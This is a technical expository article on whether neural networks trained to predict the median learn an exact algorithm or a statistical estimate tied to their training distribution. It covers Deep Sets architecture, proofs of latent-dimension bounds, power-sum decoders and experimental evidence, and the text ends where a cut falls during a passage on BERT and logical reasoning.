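# Do neural networks learn an algorithm or a statistical estimate? Evidence from predicting the median and other set functions

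## The median, networks that read sets, and the two possible answers

The median of a collection of numbers is its middle value, so the median of 0.31, 0.08, 0.77, 0.52 and 0.46 is 0.46. A neural network can learn to output medians from examples alone. A programmer generates random sets, computes each median with ordinary code, and trains the network by adjusting its weights until its outputs are close to those medians. Suppose the trained network gives nearly the right median for thousands of new random sets. It may have learned something equivalent to sorting the numbers and taking the middle one, which would work on any set, or it may have learned a formula that is nearly right for sets like those used in training but wrong for others. Testing it on more sets of the same kind cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and researchers disagree about which better describes trained networks.

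When sets are large, a very simple statistical estimate can come close to the median. If M numbers are drawn independently from one probability distribution and M is large, the variance of their median is about 1/(4M·p(m)²), where m is the median of the distribution and p(m) is its density at that point. This standard formula appears, for instance, in *On the attainment of the Wasserstein–Cramer–Rao lower bound* (2025). Numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have density 1, so the medians of sets of 501 such numbers scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.022. A program that printed 0.5 whatever its input would miss the median of a typical set by about 0.02, but it would miss by more than 0.3 on a set whose elements all lie above 0.8.

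### Set functions and order statistics

The median is a set function, meaning that its output does not depend on the order of its inputs. For example, f(a, b, c) = f(c, a, b). Mathematicians call this property permutation invariance. In this field, a "set" may contain repeated elements. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025) surveys the uses of set functions, such as recognising an object from the unordered points that a 3D scanner records.

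The mean (the total divided by the number of elements) and the maximum are set functions too. The maximum and the median are both order statistics. *Use of the median in physics and astronomy* (Lévy, 2008) defines the k-th order statistic of a sample as its k-th smallest member, so the maximum of M numbers is the M-th. When M is odd, the median is the number at position (M + 1)/2 in sorted order. When M is even, the median is usually defined as the average of the two middle numbers, so the median of {1, 2, 3, 10} is 2.5. Lévy instead picks one of the two middle numbers at random.

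The mean can be computed from the total and the number of elements, without keeping the elements themselves. In *Data Cube*, a paper on database queries, Gray and colleagues call such functions algebraic, because a summary of fixed size is enough for any number of values. They class the median as holistic, which means that no fixed number of stored values is enough for sets of every size.

The median is difficult because an element's effect on it depends on the other elements. Raising the 9 in {1, 2, 9} to 90 leaves the median at 2, while raising the 2 to 3 increases it by one. A summary consisting of the count and the total cannot distinguish {1, 2, 9} from {3, 4, 5}, since both have three elements that add up to 12, but their medians are 2 and 4. Adding the total of the squares to the summary separates this pair (86 against 50), but not {0, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 6}, which have the same count,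 total (9) and total of the squares (41), and medians of 4 and 2.

Splitting the numbers into groups does not help either. Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026) point out in *The Median is Easier than it Looks* that the maximum of several group maxima is the overall maximum, but the median of group medians need not be the overall median. For example, the groups {1, 2, 9}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8} have medians 2, 4 and 7, whose median is 4, while the median of all nine numbers is 5.

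### Deep Sets

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proposed a network that is permutation-invariant by construction. It consists of two ordinary neural networks with a sum between them:

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), where the sum runs over all x in X.

The encoder φ turns each element into a list of N numbers. It handles each element separately, so an element's encoding doesn't depend on its position or on the rest of the set. The network then adds the M encodings, coordinate by coordinate, into a single list of N numbers. Reordering the set doesn't change this sum. The decoder ρ computes the output from the sum, so all information about the set has to pass through those N numbers. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, call a function of this form sum-decomposable and the space in which the addition happens the latent space. N is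 the latent dimension.

To compute the mean, let φ(x) = (1, x), so that N = 2. For the set {2, 3, 10}, the encodings are (1, 2), (1, 3) and (1, 10), which add up to (3, 15). The first coordinate is the number of elements and the second is their total, so a decoder that divides the second by the first outputs the mean, 5. This works for sets of any size and for any numbers, although a trained decoder would have to approximate the division. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) describe Deep Sets as a machine for learning summary statistics, and the count and total are examples of such statistics. They add that summing, unlike averaging, preserves information about the size of the set.

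Sorting fits this design less well because a sorting program compares elements with one another, while the Deep Sets encoder handles one element at a time. Any comparison has to happen in the decoder, after the encoded elements have been summed. Wagstaff and colleagues note that the decoder can in principle recover the whole set from a suitable sum and work from there, but the network has to learn this in training because the architecture doesn't build it in. Other architectures combine elements earlier, including self-attention, the weighted summing at the core of modern language models. Fuchs, Wagstaff and Engelcke observe in *Permutation Invariance, DeepSets and Universal Function Approximation* that self-attention effectively becomes Deep Sets when all the quantities that determine its weights are fixed at 1.

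Training adjusts φ and ρ together. At each step a program draws a batch of sets from a fixed probability distribution, the training distribution, and computes their true medians. It runs the network on the batch, averages the squared differences between outputs and medians, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this average. Then it discards the batch and draws another. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019) drew fresh sets continuously for the median experiment in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, and they remark that this makes the usual division into training and test data meaningless. Since the same set practically never comes up twice, memorised answers cannot explain a low error, though every set still comes from the same distribution.

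An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would almost never produce. If each training set consists of 501 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that every number in a set exceeds 0.8 is about 1 in 10³⁵⁰. Every exact list of 501 numbers between 0 and 1 is equally improbable, so an input is unusual because of some feature, such as its mean or spread.

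### Distribution-dependent estimates

A distribution-dependent estimate is an output that is accurate on average only because the inputs come from a particular distribution. Training on squared error leads to such estimates whenever the sum that reaches the decoder leaves the median undetermined. Under squared error, the best estimate of an unknown quantity is its average over the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Statisticians call this the posterior mean, and *Neural Bayes estimation and selection for complex bivariate extremal dependence models* (2025) sets out the rule for neural networks that estimate parameters. Applied to a Deep Sets network with a given encoder, it makes the best possible decoder

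ρ*(z) = E[ median(X) | Σ φ(x) = z ],

which is the average median of all the sets that share the sum z, weighted by how often the training distribution produces them.

With φ(x) = (1, x), the sets {1, 2, 9} and {3, 4, 5} have the same sum, (3, 12), so the network must give the same output for both. The best output is the average of their medians, 2 and 4, weighted by how often each set appears in training. If training produced only these two sets, equally often, the best output would be 3. If {3, 4, 5} made up nine draws in ten, it would be 3.8. Neither value is the median of either set. If the encoder's sum determines the median, all sets with the same sum have the same median, so the best output is that median and doesn't depend on the training distribution.

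Estimates of this kind can be quite accurate. Lévy derives the joint distribution of the mean and the median for large samples. From this, the best straight-line prediction of the median for sets of 501 numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + 1.5 × (mean − 0.5). Its typical error is about 0.011, half the error from always answering 0.5. A Deep Sets network with N = 2 could use this formula. But if the 501 numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2, the mean and median are both near 0.1, and the formula gives about −0.1, which is less than every number in the set.

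"Estimating the median" can also mean two things. Lévy distinguishes the sample median, which belongs to a given set of numbers, from the distribution median, which belongs to the source that produced them. In the example just given, the distribution median during training is 0.5 for every set, while the sample median varies from set to set. The two targets can call for different calculations. If the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the mean of a large set estimates the distribution median better than the set's own median, whose variance is about 57 per cent larger.

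Deep Sets networks can be trained to estimate a property of the source that produced a set or to compute a property of the set itself. Zaheer and colleagues trained some to estimate the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, a measure of its spread, from 300 to 500 samples. They trained others to add up digits, using at most 10 digits in training and up to 100 in testing. *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators* (2022) presents Deep Sets as a principled framework for the first kind of task.

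When the target is a property of the source that generated the data, some dependence on the training distribution is intended, because the network has to combine the data with assumptions about which sources are likely. Shreshtth and colleagues warn that accuracy then falls when the data come from a different process than the one used in training. The median of a given set, however, has a correct value that does not depend on any distribution, so a network that needs the right distribution to find it is using something the task does not require.

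### Three meanings of "it learned the algorithm"

An algorithm here means a procedure that is accurate for every input in a stated domain, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The looser claim that a network "learned the algorithm" can mean at least three things.

Learning a set function can mean giving the correct output on every input in a domain, for example on all sets of 501 numbers between 0 and 1. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) calls this goal exact learning and contrasts it with statistical learning, which asks only for a low average error over a distribution. For the median, statistical learning makes the average of the squared error (f(X) − median(X))² small, while exact learning makes its largest value small. A large error on one set among billions can determine the largest value while hardly affecting the average.

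The claim can also mean that the average error stays low when the sets come from a distribution other than the training one, say a Gaussian instead of a uniform distribution. György and colleagues show that requiring this for all possible distributions amounts to requiring correctness on every input, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single set. Experiments test only a few distributions, so a network can have a low average error on each of them and still be wrong on some inputs. Dutta and colleagues designed networks by hand that approximate the median with a tiny average error when the inputs are uniformly distributed, and they expect the designs to work for many other continuous distributions with known bounds on range and density. They also prove that computing the median exactly takes a larger network.

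The claim can instead be that the network's internal steps match those of a named procedure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require a translation from the network's internal states to the procedure's variables that still holds when an experimenter changes those states. Consider a procedure that counts the elements below 0.5 and then searches upwards or downwards from there. If some group of neurons carries that count, an experimenter can run the network on one set, overwrite those neurons with the values they take on another set, and check whether the output changes as the procedure implies.

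Correct outputs do not show which steps produced them. The median can be found by sorting the whole set, by running a selection algorithm that never finishes sorting, or by searching for the value with the smallest total distance to the elements (for odd M, that value is the median). The psychologist David Marr distinguished in this way between what problem a system solves and how it solves it, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) applies his distinction to trained networks. A network can also follow a definite procedure exactly and still give wrong outputs. For example, it could take the mean and stretch its distance from 0.5 by half, which could give wrong medians outside its training distribution.

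Researchers who disagree about what networks learn often mean different things by the same words. Wagstaff and colleagues concluded from their 2019 experiment that a network trained to predict the median estimates it from the training distribution. Others hold that networks can acquire an algorithm. A third view is that the difference is one of degree, because a network can come extremely close to the median on almost all sets without computing it exactly. The evidence comes from tests on inputs unlike the training data, inspection of the network's internal workings, and limits on the latent dimension N, which must be at least the set size M for some set functions when φ and ρ are continuous.

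## Why an exact median needs one latent dimension per element

In 2019 Wagstaff and colleagues proved that a Deep Sets network with N = M latent dimensions can compute any continuous function of a set of M numbers exactly as ρ(Σ φ(x)), for some continuous φ and ρ. If N is smaller than M, some of these functions cannot be computed exactly with any continuous φ and ρ. Many functions need fewer than M dimensions (the sum needs only one), but the maximum needs all M, and so does the median when M is odd. A Deep Sets network with N = 100 therefore cannot compute the exact median of every set of 501 numbers, however long it trains.

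### Why continuity matters

A function is continuous if a small enough change in its input changes its output by as little as one likes. Without continuity, the requirement of one latent dimension per element no longer holds, and a single latent coordinate is enough for any function.

Zaheer and colleagues proved this for elements that come from a numbered list. The encoder turns the element with number c into 4⁻ᶜ. A set that contains the first and third elements then has the sum 4⁻¹ + 4⁻³ = 0.265625, which is 0.101 in base 4. The decoder recovers the set's members from the digits and can then compute any function of the set. This encoding fails when elements can repeat, because four copies of element 2 have the same sum as one copy of element 1. Wagstaff and colleagues fix this by giving each element its own prime number p and encoding it as −log p. The sum is then minus the logarithm of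 a product of primes, which has only one prime factorisation.

The base-4 code works in theory but fails on a computer. There are 1,001 numbers from 0 to 1 with three decimals, and the last one in the list changes the sum by only about 10⁻⁶⁰³. A standard 64-bit floating-point number stores 53 significant binary digits, which is about 27 digits in base 4. If a set contains element 1, rounding therefore erases every element numbered above 27 or so. Wagstaff and colleagues give a more extreme example with greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2 to the power 524,288 such images, so some meaningful ones must come very late in the list, and the decoder would have to distinguish sums whose differences are far too small for any hardware to store.

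The fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a numbered list, but an encoder based on that numbering is discontinuous. Any interval around 1/2, however short, contains infinitely many fractions, so some of them are far down the list and have encodings close to zero. The encoding of 1/2 itself is a fixed positive number, so the encoder jumps at 1/2, and for the same reason at every other fraction. Neural networks with the usual activation functions compute only continuous functions, so they cannot implement this encoder. Wagstaff and colleagues proved that a one-coordinate encoding exists for all finite sets of real numbers, but the proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no formula for φ.

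### The proof for the maximum

Suppose a network outputs the exact maximum of every set of M numbers between 0 and 1, and two of these sets have the same sum Σ φ(x). The decoder receives the same input for both, so they must have the same maximum, m. Replacing m with 0 in both sets changes both sums by φ(0) − φ(m). The sums are still equal, so the new sets must also have the same maximum, which is the second-largest element of each original set. Repeating this step for all M elements shows that the two original sets are identical.

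Two different sets can therefore never have the same sum. The network only has to output one element, but its latent sum determines the whole set. (The published proof removes the maximum without putting a 0 in its place, which requires the network to be correct for smaller sets as well.)

Sets of M different numbers, written in ascending order, fill an M-dimensional region because the M numbers can vary independently. The sum Σ φ(x) maps this region into N-dimensional space. This map is continuous because φ is continuous, and it never sends two different sets to the same point. A theorem from topology, invariance of domain, rules out such a map when N is smaller than M.

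The case M = 2 and N = 1 shows why. If a pair of numbers changes gradually and returns to its starting point without repeating any pair along the way, the single latent number also changes gradually and returns to its starting value. It must pass through the values between its lowest and highest once on the way up and once on the way down, so two different pairs share a latent value.

This argument requires φ to be continuous, but not the decoder. Even a discontinuous decoder would not help, because no decoder can distinguish two sets whose φ values have the same sum.

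### Extending the proof to the median

Wagstaff and colleagues did not work out which functions need M coordinates, but a short derivation from their proof answers this question for the median of an odd number of elements.

Let M = 3, and suppose a network that sums the latent vectors of its inputs outputs the exact median of every set of three numbers between 0 and 1. If two sets have the same latent sum, the network gives them the same output, so their medians are equal. Removing the median from both sets leaves two pairs whose latent sums are still equal. If we add a 0 to each pair, the sums stay equal, so the new sets also have equal medians. Each new median is the smaller member of its pair, so the smaller members are equal. Adding a 1 instead makes the larger member the median, so the larger members are equal too, and the two original sets are identical.

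For the set {0.2, 0.5, 0.9}, for example, the decoder outputs the median, 0.5. Replacing 0.5 with 0 gives {0, 0.2, 0.9}, whose median is 0.2, and replacing it with 1 gives {0.2, 0.9, 1}, whose median is 0.9. Anyone who knows φ and ρ can make both replacements using only the latent sum, by subtracting φ(0.5) and adding φ(0) or φ(1), and can therefore recover the whole set from that sum.

The same padding works for every odd M. Replacing the median with 0 makes the next lower element the new median, and repeating this reveals every element below the original median. Doing the same with 1s, starting from the original set, reveals the elements above it. For {0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9}, the median is 0.5, padding with 0s gives 0.3 and then 0.1, and padding with 1s gives 0.8 and then 0.9. The sum again determines the whole set, so N must be at least M.

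The encoder processes each element separately, and any element could be the median, depending on the others. The sum therefore has to preserve the exact value of every element, even though most small changes to the other elements don't affect the median. The derivation does not cover even M, where the median is the average of the two middle elements. For M = 2 the median is the mean, so one coordinate is enough.

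### Why M coordinates are enough

The proof that N = M suffices uses power sums, which are the sums of the elements, their squares, their cubes, and so on up to their M-th powers. For M = 3 the encoder is φ(x) = (x, x², x³). The sets {1, 2, 6} and {0, 4, 5} have equal totals (9) and equal sums of squares (41), but the encoder separates them because their sums of cubes are 225 and 189.

The decoder can recover {1, 2, 6} from 9, 41 and 225 in two steps. As Melánová, Sturmfels and Winter (2021), in *Recovery from Power Sums*, explain, formulas known as Newton's identities turn power sums into the coefficients of a polynomial, and the roots of this polynomial are the original numbers. The coefficients here are:

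- the sum of the elements, 9
- the sum of the products of pairs, (9 × 9 − 41)/2 = 20
- the product of all three, (20 × 9 − 9 × 41 + 225)/3 = 12

The polynomial is t³ − 9t² + 20t − 12, which equals (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 6). Its roots are 1, 2 and 6, and the middle root is the median, 2.

This decoder is continuous because the roots of a polynomial change continuously with its coefficients, as *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) explains. Zaheer and colleagues used M + 1 coordinates, including the sum of the zeroth powers. Wagstaff and colleagues dropped that sum because it always equals M. They also extended the construction to sets with fewer than M elements by filling the empty places with a fixed value outside the allowed range.

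The construction gives the exact median of every set of M numbers, so it is an algorithm in the sense used here. A Deep Sets network with N = M could therefore, in principle, compute medians by an algorithm, though not one that resembles ordinary sorting.

In practice the calculation is badly conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the sums cause large errors in the result. Shrinking the pair of sets above by a factor of 1,000 and moving it to 0.5 gives {0.500, 0.504, 0.505} and {0.501, 0.502, 0.506}. The medians differ by 0.002, but the first two power sums are the same and the third differs by only 0.000000036, so the decoder has to magnify this difference more than 50,000 times. The problem gets worse when M is large. With M = 500, an element equal to 0.9 adds about 10⁻²³ to the last coordinate, while an element equal to 1 adds 1. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, so the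 smaller contribution is lost when the two are added.

Part of this problem affects every encoder, not only powers. *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* (2023) proves that no sum of encodings is bi-Lipschitz if the encoder φ has a derivative at even one point. A bi-Lipschitz map keeps the distance between two outputs within fixed multiples of the distance between the two inputs. If two nearby elements move apart by a small distance δ in opposite directions, the changes in their encodings nearly cancel, and the sum changes by much less than δ. The sum can therefore be different for every set and still separate some sets very poorly. *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures* (2024) also stresses this distinction.

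A stricter limit applies to networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so a ReLU encoder consists of straight-line pieces. If a − δ and a + δ lie on the same piece, their encodings add up to exactly 2φ(a). The encodings of {a − δ, a + δ, 1} and {a, a, 1} then have the same sum, so the network gives both sets the same output, although their medians are a + δ and a. No Deep Sets network with a ReLU encoder can therefore compute the exact median of M numbers for any odd M ≥ 3, whatever N is. This applies to the networks in the median experiment, which used ReLU units.

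This error can be very small, however. On a piece of length ℓ, the two medians can differ by ℓ/2, so the network must be wrong by at least ℓ/4 on one of the two sets. With 1,000 pieces of equal length between 0 and 1, this lower bound is 0.00025. The theorem that N = M is enough requires a suitable continuous φ, which a ReLU network can only approximate.

### Approximation can be much easier, or just as hard

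A limit on exact computation would matter little if a network with small N could always come as close as desired. For the maximum it can. In their 2021 paper, Wagstaff and colleagues use φ(x) = exp(ax) and ρ(z) = (log z)/a, which gives

(1/a) log Σ exp(ax).

This needs only one latent coordinate. The sum is at least as large as its largest term and at most M times as large, so the output lies between the true maximum and the maximum plus (log M)/a. For {0.2, 0.5, 0.9} and a = 10, the output is about 0.902 instead of 0.9. A large enough a makes the error as small as desired, but no finite a makes it zero for every set.

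For M = 500 and an error of at most 0.01, a must be about log(500)/0.01 ≈ 621. An element equal to 1 then has an encoding of about 10²⁷⁰. This fits into a 64-bit number, whose limit is about 10³⁰⁸. But networks usually compute with 32 bits or fewer. The limit of a 32-bit number is about 3 × 10³⁸, so the encoding of every element above 0.143 would overflow. Programs that compute this formula usually avoid the problem by first subtracting the maximum from all the elements. The Deep Sets encoder can't do this because it processes each element separately. It could subtract a fixed value, such as 1, but then the encodings of all elements below about 0.83 would round to zero.

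The maximum therefore needs M coordinates for exact computation and one for approximation, at least with unlimited numerical precision. Other functions remain difficult even to approximate. The example that Wagstaff and colleagues construct is an alternating sum: sort the elements from largest to smallest, then add the first, subtract the second, add the third, and so on. For numbers between 0 and 1 the result always lies between 0 and 1, so a program that printed 0.5 for every set would never be wrong by more than 0.5. They prove that no Deep Sets network with continuous φ and ρ and N smaller than M has a smaller worst-case error than this, even if N is only one short. (They state the result for numbers between −1 and 1, where all the errors are twice as large.)

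The proof is short for M = 2 and N = 1. The alternating sum of two numbers is their difference, which is 1 for {0, 1} and 0 for any set {a, a}. Because φ is continuous, it takes every value between φ(0) and φ(1) as its input moves from 0 to 1, so at some point a it equals their average. Then 2φ(a) = φ(0) + φ(1), which means {a, a} and {0, 1} have the same latent sum. The network therefore gives both sets the same output, but the correct answers are 0 and 1, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them.

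For M = 3 and N = 2, every set {1, b, b} has an alternating sum of 1, and every set {a, a, 0} has an alternating sum of 0. A collision requires φ(1) + 2φ(b) = 2φ(a) + φ(0), which gives one equation per coordinate in the unknowns a and b. With φ(x) = (x, x²), the solution is a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. The sets {1, 0.25, 0.25} and {0.75, 0.75, 0} both sum to 1.5, and their squares both sum to 1.125.

Wagstaff and colleagues use the Borsuk–Ulam theorem to prove that a solution exists, since having as many unknowns as equations does not guarantee one. They can apply the theorem because the alternating signs give the equations a symmetry. By this theorem, a continuous map from an n-dimensional cube centred on zero into n-dimensional space must be zero somewhere if it takes opposite values at opposite points of the cube's surface. A zero of the map they construct corresponds to a collision, so a collision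 exists for every continuous φ and every M.

*Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling* (Sved, Nambiar and Siegel, 2026) uses the same theorem differently and extends the lower bound to sets of points with d coordinates each. For Deep Sets to approximate every continuous function of such sets, N must be at least d(M − 1), and 2Md + 1 is known to be enough. For sets of single numbers, this method gives a lower bound of M − 1, one less than the exact minimum, M.

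They also point out that the case treated here is the hard one, because a network trained on one function can learn an encoder for that function and discard whatever information it does not need. If one fixed encoder had to serve every set function, with only the decoder changing, the sum would obviously have to distinguish all sets. The limit for the alternating sum holds even when the encoder is specific to that function.

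The alternating sum result does not carry over to the median, which can be approximated well with far fewer than M coordinates, even though computing it exactly requires at least M when M is odd. An encoder that works like a histogram can approximate the median with a value of N that depends on the permitted error and not on M. In this respect, the median is closer to the maximum than to the alternating sum. The two colliding sets above have different medians, 0.25 and 0.75, but they show a limit of the encoder (x, x²), not of every encoder with two coordinates.

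### What the theorems leave open

These theorems concern what some choice of φ and ρ can represent, not what training finds. For N = M, a decoder that recovers a set from its power sums exists, but training may never find it or an equivalent. Wagstaff and colleagues note that more than M coordinates may train better in practice, even though M are enough in theory. A large N also doesn't guarantee that a network will use an algorithm. With N = 1,000 and sets of 501 numbers, it could still learn to predict the median from the mean and ignore the remaining coordinates.

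The limit for small N also does not determine the average error. If N is smaller than M and M is odd, the network must be wrong on some set, and since the network and the median are both continuous, it must be wrong on similar sets too. But the errors may be tiny, or the training distribution may almost never produce those sets. The straight-line formula based on the mean, which needs only two coordinates, already has a small average error on large sets drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Regularities in the data can lower the requirement further. If every training set consisted of evenly spaced numbers, the median would always equal the mean, and a network with N = 2 could be exact on all of them. Wagstaff and colleagues chose the median to investigate experimentally how quickly a trained network's average error falls as N grows.

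## First view: the network estimates from its training distribution

On this view, training makes a network accurate on average over its training distribution. For large sets, the network can achieve this by estimating the median, without any procedure for finding the middle value. Wagstaff and colleagues concluded this from an experiment in their 2019 paper.

### The 2019 dimension sweep

Wagstaff and colleagues trained Deep Sets networks to predict the median while varying the set size M and the latent dimension N. They expected the necessary N to increase with M, possibly without bound.

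The encoder φ had three fully connected layers and the decoder ρ had two. Each layer had 1,000 ReLU units, except for the encoder's last layer, whose N units produced the latent vector. The layers were made large for such a simple task so that N would be the only bottleneck.

Each input set came from a uniform, a Gaussian or a Gamma distribution, the last of which produces only positive numbers and has a long right tail. Wagstaff and colleagues give the range of the uniform distribution, 0 to 1, but no parameters for the other two. Their conference slides list set sizes of 15, 30, 60, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, and plot N on a scale from 1 to 1,000.

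Each training run used 500 batches of 32 sets, or 16,000 sets. The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, started at 0.001 and shrank by 1% after every batch. At the end of each run, the experimenters recorded the RMSE, smoothed over the most recent batches. They repeated every combination of M and N 500 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

For each set size, they then looked for the critical point, the smallest N whose error was less than 10% above the lowest error for that size. If the lowest error for sets of 100 numbers were 0.020, for example, the critical point would be the smallest N with an error below 0.022.

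For every set size M, the error fell as N grew and then levelled off. The critical point rose roughly linearly with M but stayed below M. The slides label the critical-point axis only up to 100, so for the largest sets, which have 500 numbers, the critical point is about a fifth of M or less.

The proof that an exact median needs M coordinates covered only odd M, but all these set sizes except 15 are even. The proof extends to even M if the median is the lower of the two middle numbers instead of their average, because padding with 0s and 1s then reveals every element in the same way. Wagstaff and colleagues seem to have used this definition, since they give 0.5000 as the correct median of the 500 numbers 0.002, 0.004, ..., 1.0, whose two middle numbers are 0.500 and 0.502. No network at a critical point below M could therefore have been exact on every set.

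Wagstaff and colleagues explain the low critical points by saying that the models learn to estimate the median for sets from the training distribution, rather than learning "an algorithmic solution for computing the median". An estimate doesn't need all the information in a set, so it can work with fewer than M coordinates. They also tested one trained network on three hand-made sets, and it did much worse on the two that would almost never appear in training.

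The networks with N above M provide the better evidence for this reading. A network with N = 1,000 and sets of 500 numbers has enough coordinates for an encoding that distinguishes all sets. Yet its error was at most slightly lower than that of networks with a fifth as many coordinates as elements, which cannot be exact. If the larger networks had learned an exact procedure, their error should have dropped sharply, unless something else in the training kept it high.

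*Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* repeated the sweep with sets of vectors. It ordered the vectors by their first coordinate, breaking ties by the next, and trained networks to output the middle one. The encoder was a single linear layer followed by SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Under the same 10% rule, the critical N grew as a power of the set size and of the number of coordinates per vector, rather than exponentially. The paper presents this as support for its theorem that polynomially many latent coordinates are enough. Since a rising critical N is compatible with different interpretations, the claim that the networks estimate needs a further argument about what training rewards.

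### Why training favours an estimate

Write z for the latent sum Σ φ(x). The average squared error of a Deep Sets network splits into two parts:

E[(ρ(z) − median)²] = E[Var(median | z)] + E[(ρ(z) − E[median | z])²].

The first part measures how much the median varies among sets with the same latent sum. Only a better encoder can reduce it. The second part measures how far the decoder's output is from the average median of those sets, and the best decoder makes it zero.

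An exact procedure would make both parts zero. But a good estimate leaves little error for a better encoder to remove.

Unusual sets have almost no influence on this average. If every training set consists of 500 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only about six sets in a million have a median below 0.4 or above 0.6, and a run of 16,000 sets has about a 10% chance of containing even one. If a network were wrong by 0.3 on all these sets and had an RMSE of 0.00600 on the rest, its overall RMSE would be only about 0.00605.

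When the sets are drawn from three distributions with different medians, a network can also get close to the right answer by recognising which distribution a set came from and giving that distribution's median. A few sums are enough to recognise the source of a large set. For instance, any set with a negative element must come from the Gaussian, since the other two distributions produce no negative numbers.

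### What one or two sums reveal about the median

For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, we can calculate the error of simple estimates to leading order, keeping only the term that dominates when M is large. For M = 500, as for the sets of 501 numbers considered earlier, always answering 0.5 gives an RMSE of about 0.022. The straight-line formula based on the mean, 0.5 + 1.5 × (mean − 0.5), gives about 0.011.

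A short calculation explains the factor of 1.5. Ferguson, in *Asymptotic Joint Distribution of Sample Mean and a Sample Quantile*, derives how the mean and the median of a large sample vary together, a result that Laplace first found almost 200 years earlier. For uniform numbers, the variance of the mean is 1/(12M), the variance of the median is 1/(4M), and their covariance is 1/(8M). The factor is the covariance divided by the variance of the mean:

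(1/8) / (1/12) = 1.5.

The variance that remains is

(1/4 − (1/8)² / (1/12)) / M = 1/(16M),

whose square root is about 0.011 for M = 500. For large samples the mean and median together follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so to leading order no other formula based on the mean alone does better.

The factor of 1.5 is specific to uniform numbers. Ferguson's results imply a factor of 1 for a Gaussian distribution and 0.5 for a double exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails on both sides. If the mean of a set is 0.02 above the centre of its distribution, the best estimate of its median is 0.03 above the centre for uniform numbers, 0.02 for Gaussian numbers and 0.01 for double exponential numbers. A network that relies on the mean has to learn this factor from its training distribution.

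Counting the elements on one side of 0.5 works better still. Bahadur (1966), in *A note on quantiles in large samples*, proved that such a count nearly determines the median of a large sample. In the form that Ghosh (1971), in *A New Proof of the Bahadur Representation of Quantiles and an Application*, gives for any quantile, the approximation for the median is

median of the set ≈ m + (G − 1/2) / p(m),

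where m is the median of the distribution, p(m) is its density there, and G is the proportion of elements above m. For uniform numbers between 0 and 1, m = 0.5 and p(m) = 1, so the estimate is simply G.

Suppose 240 of the 500 elements are below 0.5 and 260 are above. The middle of the set is then about 10 elements above 0.5. Neighbouring elements are 0.002 apart on average, so the median should be about 0.5 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.52. Bahadur's approximation also gives 260/500 = 0.52.

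The estimate is not exact because the gaps between neighbouring elements vary. A gap's standard deviation is about as large as its average, 0.002, so the total error over k gaps is about √k × 0.002. The number of elements below 0.5 typically differs from 250 by about 9, so the error is about √9 × 0.002 = 0.006. The limit law in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bahadur representation* implies an RMSE of about 0.63 × M^(−3/4), which is also 0.0060 for M = 500.

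| Estimate (uniform numbers, M = 500) | What it uses | RMSE | Share of the median's variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nothing | 0.022 | 0% |
| 0.5 + 1.5 × (mean − 0.5) | the total | 0.011 | 75% |
| 1 − (number below 0.5)/500 | one count | 0.006 | 93% |

The count becomes more informative as sets grow. It leaves about 16% of the variance unexplained at M = 100 and 7% at M = 500.

A Deep Sets network can compute this estimate with N = 1. Its encoder outputs 0 for elements below 0.5 and 1 for elements above, and its decoder divides the sum by 500. A continuous encoder can't jump from 0 to 1, but if it rises over an interval 0.002 wide, only one element on average falls within that interval, so the count is almost unchanged.

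More counts reduce the error further. Seven coordinates could count the elements below 0.44, 0.46, and so on up to 0.56, a range that contains nearly all the training medians. The decoder would interpolate between the two thresholds where the count passes 250, with an RMSE of about 0.0025. For 500 numbers between 0.8 and 1, all seven counts would be zero, which implies only that the median is above 0.56. With the single count, the estimate for the same set would be 1, although its median is near 0.9.

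These calculations explain how a network can predict medians accurately with N far below M. They don't show that trained networks use these particular sums, and they don't predict a critical point that rises roughly in proportion to M.

### A parallel case in logical reasoning

When N is smaller than M, a Deep Sets network's architecture alone prevents it from computing an exact median. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a case where the architecture was not the obstacle. They trained BERT on simple logic problems. BERT is a language model from 2018 that uses the transformer, a type of network built on self-attention.

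Each problem lists some facts, such as "Alice is smart", and some rules, such as "if smart and cautious, then sad". The network has to decide whether a further statement about Alice follows. A standard procedure, forward chaining, solves all such problems. It applies every rule whose conditions are known to hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The depth of a problem is roughly the number of rounds it requires, and ranged from 0 to 6 in the experiments.

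Zhang and colleagues first set BERT's weights by hand so that its first layer parsed the text and each later layer performed one round of forward chaining. This network solved every problem up to depth 10. They then tested whether training would produce an equally reliable network.

They generated the training problems in two ways. In the rule-priority method, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements follow. In the label-priority method, they first decided at random which statements are true and then picked facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce every problem in the domain, but with different probabilities. For each method they generated 560,000 problems, 80,000 per depth, and trained a separate network on part of them. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy on new problems.

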